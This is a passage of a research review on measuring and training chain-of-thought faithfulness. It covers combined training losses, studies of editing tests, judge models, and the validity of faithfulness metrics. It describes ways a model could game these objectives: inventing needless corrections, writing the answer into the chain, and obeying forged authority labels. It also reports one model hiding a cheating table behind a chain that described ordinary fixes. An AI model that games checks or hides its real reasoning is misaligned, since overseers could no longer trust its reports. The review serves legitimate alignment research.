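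Consistency alone isn't enough, because a model that answers 27 when 8 pencils are lost and 29 when 6 are lost meets both requirements and is wrong both times. Pres and colleagues accept that a model could also meet them with uselessly cautious answers, and they recommend training for consistency alongside an ordinary objective. They leave open whether consistency training could harm abilities that need flexibility. Another objection is that someone still has to specify which relationship should hold. They reply that checking whether two responses agree is easier than producing the right response. That seems true for rewording but less convincing for an edited chain of thought, where the right relationship depends on who made the edit.

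### A combined objective

The three demands that survive from the earlier arguments are invariance to rewording, visible repair of errors the model can check, and obedience to authorised edits. They can go into one loss:

L = L_task + a·L_reword + b·L_repair + c·L_edit

Here a, b and c set the importance of each demand, and L_task is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. The other terms could be:

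- L_reword = KL(p(Y|X,T) ‖ p(Y|X,T_r)), where T_r is a rewording of the chain that keeps its information and its doubts. Akter and colleagues subtract a divergence of this form for breaking edits. Here it is added, because the answer should not move.
- L_repair = −log σ(β[Δ(c) − Δ(s)]), where c is a continuation that names and corrects the error, and s is one that builds on it. Δ measures how much likelier a continuation has become than it was for a frozen copy of the model, on a logarithmic scale. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts.
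- L_edit = −log p(Y_e|X,T_e), where T_e contains an edit that the software has labelled as authorised, and Y_e is the answer a program computes from it.

The repair term comes from *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), which ranks an explicit correction above the next step the model would take if it missed the error. That comparison doesn't cover silent bypass, so a trainer would also need pairs in which s returns to the right value without comment.

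| Training example | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| "Take 8 from 20 and 12 remain" | 22, with the same confidence as before | Any shift in the answer |
| "20 − 8 = 14 left" | "That should be 12", then 22 | 24, or 22 without comment |
| "Loses 6", with no authority | "The question says 8", then 22 | 24, or 22 without comment |
| "Loses 6", labelled as the teacher's change | 24 | 22 |
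| "20 − 8 = 12 left", with nothing wrong | Continue to 22 | An invented correction |

The sensitivity penalty doesn't fit this objective. After "14 left", it would make 22 less likely, whereas the repair term makes a correction leading to 22 more likely. A model could satisfy both by correcting the line when it can write more before answering and giving a wrong answer when it must answer immediately, but nobody would want that. CoT Gradient looks like a better way to maintain reliance, because it allows corrections in the chain.

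The proportion of damaged chains also matters. As the earlier calculation showed, a model that often sees errors has good reason to rely less on its own steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that, in experiments on artificial reasoning problems, low noise in the training data was critical for answers to depend on the written steps. Recovery training differs because a correction can follow the error, but a trainer should probably still keep most chains intact, as Wu and colleagues did.

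### Which parts have researchers trained together?

None of these studies trained models to meet all three demands together. Akter and colleagues trained for accuracy and sensitivity but only measured the effect of rewording. Amjith and colleagues trained for accuracy and recovery but didn't reward visible repair. Somov and colleagues' training on edited mediators mostly made models more accurate, without making them much more likely to follow the edits. Chen, Ji and Evans trained on both harmless and meaningful edits, but they edited input sentences rather than reasoning.

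The closest evidence comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues' *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). They had three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of thought for each question, scored the chains with one test of faithfulness, and trained each model on its best ones. In some runs, they also trained it against the worst. They then checked whether the models improved on other tests. Four of these were versions of Lanham and colleagues' edits: truncation, an added mistake, paraphrase and filler.

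Training a model for one editing test improved its results on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. In the rest, roughly a third, results on the other test stayed the same or got worse. Gains did not transfer consistently between the added-mistake test and the paraphrase test, the two that matter most here. Combining the parameter changes of separately trained models partly helped. But the added-mistake test rewards a model for lowering the probability of its original answer, so even the combined models learned to be sensitive to errors rather than to repair them.

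Sun and colleagues made a model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. Training for this test transferred more reliably, improving results on the text-based tests in 47 of 55 cases. The test also has an advantage for error correction, because it doesn't insert a false line that the model has to follow. However, it covers only knowledge that the model wrote down.

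### How a model could game the objective

The repair term is the easiest to exploit, because a model could write "wait, that's wrong" after many steps whether or not they contain errors. Wu and colleagues did not penalise needless corrections, so this habit wouldn't show up in their scores. Training on intact chains, with invented corrections as rejected responses, would penalise it. A model could also learn to recognise the experimenter's errors and miss its own, which is roughly what happened in Wu and colleagues' study. The remedy is to collect errors that the model has really made, but these are hard to find on problems where no program can check each step.

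If a judge model decides what counts as a correction, the judge's instructions become part of the training objective. For example, a model trained against a judge with Jia and Mu's original instructions could receive the full score for silent bypass.

A written correction might also have no effect on the answer, as when a model remembers the answer to a familiar problem. Training that stops the model from going straight from the question to the answer would help. But the model could get around this training by writing the finished answer into the chain and copying it out, so that the chain fully determines the answer without explaining it. Something like this happened in the program-repair task, where one model's chain described ordinary bug fixes and then included the cheating table.

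The term for authorised edits could teach a model to obey anything that carries the right label, including text from an attacker who has copied the label. The software should therefore put the label where no user, tool or document can write. The training data should include forged labels in ordinary text, and also genuine labels on impossible claims, such as "20 − 8 = 14", so that the model learns to question those claims.

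## Do the tests measure what they claim to?

A faithfulness test gives each chain of thought a score or a verdict. It's useful only if faithful chains tend to do better on it than unfaithful ones. This is hard to check, because nobody has a record of how a model reached its answer. So researchers have built cases where they know the model's reasons in advance, or asked people to judge finished chains.

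Many of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a test rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the test tends to rate faithful chains as more suspicious than unfaithful ones.

### Giving a model known reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edited one copy of a model to encode that she is a researcher and another to encode that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good test, run on the first copy, should score the researcher explanation above the lawyer explanation. *Causal diagnosticity*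 is the share of pairs for which the test scores the faithful explanation higher, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

The table summarises their main results for four of Lanham and colleagues' tests, across four tasks and two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

| Test | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the chain with filler | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
| Truncate the chain | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.86 |
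| Add a mistake | 0.54 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Paraphrase | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.56 |

Adding a mistake, the edit most like the slip in the pencil chain, did little better than guessing. These scores measure how far the answer's probability moved. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the filler test's score fell to between 0.44 and 0.50 on the smaller model, so a yes-or-no version loses most of the useful information.

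The filler test's lead may not hold in practice. The explanations in the table were written to bring out the difference between the two copies. With explanations that the smaller model wrote itself, the filler test averaged 0.50, down from 0.68. The main results also come from stating the new fact in the prompt. When Zaman and Srivastava changed the model's parameters instead, the filler test scored 0.50 on two tasks and 0.77 on a third. They found signs that some of these edits had failed, especially on a task about capital cities. If an edit fails, the "faithful" label is wrong, which may explain a low score.

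Another way to know the model's reasons is to choose tasks whose answers reveal them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes work by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, who built tasks in which the output can show which intermediate computations the model must have done. In an invented example, a model gets a numbered list of thirty made-up words and has to reply with the word whose number matches the number of pencils left after the loss. If it replies with word 12, it almost certainly worked out the 12. A chain that contains "14 left" but ends with word 12 has then misreported a step.

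*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva also found that some editing tests scored below chance. *Varied Explanations* objects that such labels remain tied to particular tasks, so a test's score may not carry over to other kinds of question. My invented task is also limited, because the reply shows that the model computed 12 but not whether it took the 12 from its chain.

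### Asking people to judge

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models and had two experts label each one. The experts first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the chains they couldn't agree on. They looked for visible signs of trouble, such as reasoning that seems made to fit an answer, or steps that don't connect. The most common sign was a skipped step.

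Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detection methods against these labels. They report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms. Random guessing scored from 10 to 47, depending on the model and the questions, so the raw scores are hard to compare. The table shows how many points above guessing each method scored, averaged across the four models.

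| Method | Algebra | Logic | Common misconceptions | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a mistake | 27 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Paraphrase | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Remove steps | 7 | 2 | 9 | −3 |
| Have a language model judge the whole chain | 34 | 36 | 27 | 23 |

Adding a mistake to the reasoning worked much better as a test in algebra than elsewhere. Shen and colleagues explain that an edit is informative only if it changes a step the answer depends on, and most steps in a calculation feed into the next one. In a biology answer, the altered sentence may be an aside.

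The judge did best in every subject, but it had an advantage because it looks for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, as did the experts who supplied the labels. If a model remembers the answer to the pencil problem and writes a flawless derivation for it, the judge and the experts could both mistake the derivation for the model's actual reasoning, and this shared error would count as a success for the judge in the table.

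### A score that pointed the wrong way

Angdembay and colleagues used the same human labels to test a graded version of step removal. The score is the average size of the change in the probability of the model's answer when a single step is deleted. A high score means that the answer depends on many of the written steps, which is supposed to indicate faithfulness. On 633 chains from two open-weight models, the score's AUROC was 0.349, so reversing it would have worked better, at 0.651.

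Their explanation is that a model that understands a problem can fill in a deleted step. If someone deletes "20 − 8 = 12" from the pencil chain, a capable model can work out the 12 again from the question. Its confidence in 22 hardly changes, so the chain gets a low score. When a chain was written to justify an answer chosen in advance, the model may depend so much on the exact wording that it can't recover from a deletion, so the chain gets a high score. The averages fit this account. Among chains with correct answers, those that people judged faithful averaged 0.230, and those judged to be after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405.

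The first half of the explanation is convincing, and recovery causes the same problem for tests with inserted errors. The second half is harder to accept, because a model that had really settled on its answer in advance shouldn't need the steps, which is why Lanham and colleagues removed them. The difficulty of the problem could explain both halves. When a problem is hard for a model, its answer is easy to disturb, and its written reasoning is more likely to skip steps and look suspicious to a reader. Comparing chains for equally hard problems would help separate the two explanations.

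Angdembay and colleagues ran a second experiment without human labels. They took chains that didn't mention a hint, even though the hint had turned a wrong answer into the right one, and compared them with chains from problems the model had solved without help. Step removal again did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for the two models. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't fully independent evidence, because a model can be expected to re-derive answers to problems it has already solved alone. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives another reason to be cautious about this type of test, because blocking access to the chain ranked two models in the wrong order.

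Step removal may still measure reliance, because people labelled how the reasoning looked, and an answer can depend heavily on reasoning that looks bad. Angdembay and colleagues similarly argue that the score may be useful as a measure of how tightly the answer and the text are coupled, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as the truth about faithfulness. As an example of the danger, they cite a detection method that agreed closely with the step-removal score (a correlation of 0.87) but did no better than chance against the human labels.

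### Correct and incorrect answers

In these data, 69 percent of the unfaithful chains ended in a wrong answer. Labeling each chain as unfaithful or not based only on whether its answer was wrong would give an AUROC of about 0.70. A method can therefore look good at detecting unfaithful reasoning when it mostly detects wrong answers. To remove this effect, Angdembay and colleagues examined correct and incorrect answers separately.

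| Method | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

(The judge's figures come from all 1,303 labelled chains, because step-removal scores existed for only two of the four models.)

When an answer is wrong, a test has to tell an honest mistake from an unfaithful one. Step removal couldn't do this, and neither could any other method without a judge that Angdembay and colleagues tried on the text or the model's answers. The judge could, though less well than when the answers were correct, and it scored only 0.60 to 0.66 on each model taken alone. It wasn't given the correct answers, so it wasn't simply checking the model's answers against them.

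The 69 percent figure is less certain than the split itself. The share was about 52 percent in the labels that Shen and colleagues' paper describes, and the public release has since changed. The experts could probably also tell which answers were wrong when they labelled the chains, which might have made them more suspicious of those chains. The judge's results come from one model with one set of instructions.

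### When the judge decides the result

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of classifying the same chains of thought. The chains came from 10,276 cases in which a hint had led one of 12 open-weight models to switch to a wrong answer. A chain counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. A keyword search classed 74.4 percent as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models, which voted on the chains the search had missed, raised this to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the chain presented the hint as a reason for the answer, classed 69.7 percent as faithful.

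The panel method and Claude differed most on hints that gave someone's opinion, classing 97.3 percent and 53.9 percent of chains as faithful, respectively. In Young's example, a model writes that a professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also led to B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude does not, because the text presents the professor's view as incidental.

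Both readings are defensible, but they suit different purposes. For someone monitoring the model, a mention of the professor may be enough, since it gives them a reason to check whether the professor influenced the answer. Claude's stricter reading seems better for judging whether the chain of thought explains the answer honestly, because the model had given a different answer before it saw the hint.

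The choice also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the panel method and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which ranking is more accurate. The keyword figure is uncertain because his breakdown by type of hint implies about 82 percent rather than 74.4, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the panel and Claude.

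The hint test might measure the wrong thing even if every mention of a hint were identified correctly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain can leave out a hint because it is incomplete, without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning. The study took chains that had failed the hint test and applied the unlearning test that Sun and colleagues also used. For one small Llama model, at least half of the chains that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when the model was made to unlearn it.

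A second argument in that study is weaker. The chance that at least one sampled chain mentions the hint rises with more samples, which the study treats as a sign of incompleteness. With one type of hint, it reached nearly 90 percent at 16 samples for a small Gemma model. But this chance must rise whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If each chain independently has a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 will do so about 89 percent of the time, even though someone who reads a single chain will usually see no mention of it.

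### Two models that the same edits can't separate

Better labels and judges would still leave one problem. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove in *SIFT* that if two models respond identically to every edit in a test, no score based on those responses can distinguish them, even if only one model uses its chain of thought.

Suppose one model works through its chain of thought line by line but silently recalculates any result that looks wrong. Another works out 22 while reading the question, then writes a chain that has no effect on its answer. An experimenter changes "12 left" in both chains to 13, 14 and 15 in turn, and both models answer 22 every time. The score is calculated from those answers, so both models get the same score. More questions of the same type or a cleverer formula won't tell them apart.

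The result applies only to a fixed set of edits, so a new edit can distinguish the models. For example, the experimenter could delete the question and leave only "12 are left, 10 are new" in the chain. The first model can still add the numbers and get 22, but the second no longer has the question it relied on. The theorem also doesn't establish how often real models form such pairs. If two models gave the same response to every possible text, only evidence from their activations could distinguish them, and that evidence has its own difficulties.

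In *SIFT*, Mohammad and colleagues applied several detectors to 14,996 chains and checked whether the verdicts stayed the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing. More than 80 percent of the instability came from differences between random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, although they had predicted that changes like paraphrasing would cause much of it. Combining four seeds brought other detectors almost level with the one they had designed to be stable (0.71 against 0.72 on their combined measure). Combining seeds won't fix everything, though, because every existing detector lost at least 0.15 in AUROC when they moved it to new subjects, models or languages.

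### Does training for one test improve the others?

If several tests measure the same property, training a model to do well on one should improve its results on the rest. In their training experiments, Sun and colleagues found only partial transfer between tests. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrase result in 8 of 12 cases.

Their combined models show the pattern in more detail. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, they merged the parameter changes from pairs of separately trained models to make six combinations. The table shows how far each edit moved the probability of the original answer.

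| Edit | Movement wanted | Before training | Six combined models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate the chain | Large | 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Add a mistake | Large | 0.10 | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Replace with filler | Large | 0.15 | 0.23 to 0.38 |
| Paraphrase | None | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

All six models became more sensitive to the three damaging edits but moved slightly further from the ideal on paraphrase. Sun and colleagues suggest that training for sensitivity can harm invariance. A simpler description is that the models became easier to disturb, which improves their scores on three of the tests and worsens them on the fourth. Accuracy on the science questions rose after every kind of training in the study, so the models hadn't become worse at the task in general.

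The size of this conflict depends on the method and the data. Akter and colleagues, who also trained for sensitivity, found that their model became *more* stable under rewording. Sun and colleagues found that training on added mistakes improved results on the other editing tests in 7 of 18 cases for science questions and 14 of 18 for logic questions.

Even transfer wouldn't prove that the tests are valid. Truncation, added mistakes and filler all give higher scores when the probability of the original answer falls, so the scores can improve together for reasons unrelated to honest reasoning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether the tests agree under training, not whether any of them is valid.

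### Which tests are worth keeping?

Most of the tests can still answer a narrower question than "Is this chain faithful?"

| Test | Question it can help answer | Result to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or truncate steps | Does the model need this text to reach its answer? | Accuracy with no chain at all |
| Insert an error | Can this line mislead the model, and does it mention the error? | Propagation, visible repair and silent bypass, counted separately |
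| Paraphrase | Does the answer depend on the exact wording? | Whether the paraphrase kept the model's doubts |
| Use a judge | Could a reader find the problem in the text? | Agreement with people on a sample of the same chains |

The judge is currently the best-supported method for choosing which chains a person should read. To find out whether an answer depends on a line, an experimenter still has to edit something, preferably in a calculation where a program can work out what should follow. Neither method can replace the other, because a judge can't detect whether a well-written step had any effect, and a changed answer doesn't show that a reader would have understood why it changed.

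Young recommends that researchers publish the judge's full instructions, apply at least two classifiers to the same chains, report the range of results, and avoid comparing percentages from studies that used different classifiers. Jia and Mu's results varied across four sets of judge instructions, which supports this advice.

Besides the judge, studies that edit chains should report the exact edit, how far into the chain it came, whether the later steps were deleted, and whether the model could write anything more before it answered. They should also report how difficult the problems are, and the simplest measure is how often the model solves them without a chain. Experimenters should rerun the unedited chains and some harmlessly edited ones, with several random seeds, to find out how often the answer changes anyway.

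An informative result for the pencil problem might read like this (the numbers are invented): "We changed the first subtraction, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. It gave the answer that follows from the error in 12 percent of continuations, pointed out the error in 30 percent, and reached the right answer without comment in 55 percent. After a harmless rewording, 2 percent of its answers were wrong. Without a chain, it solved 40 percent of these problems." A single faithfulness score of 0.12 or 0.88 would leave out nearly all of this.
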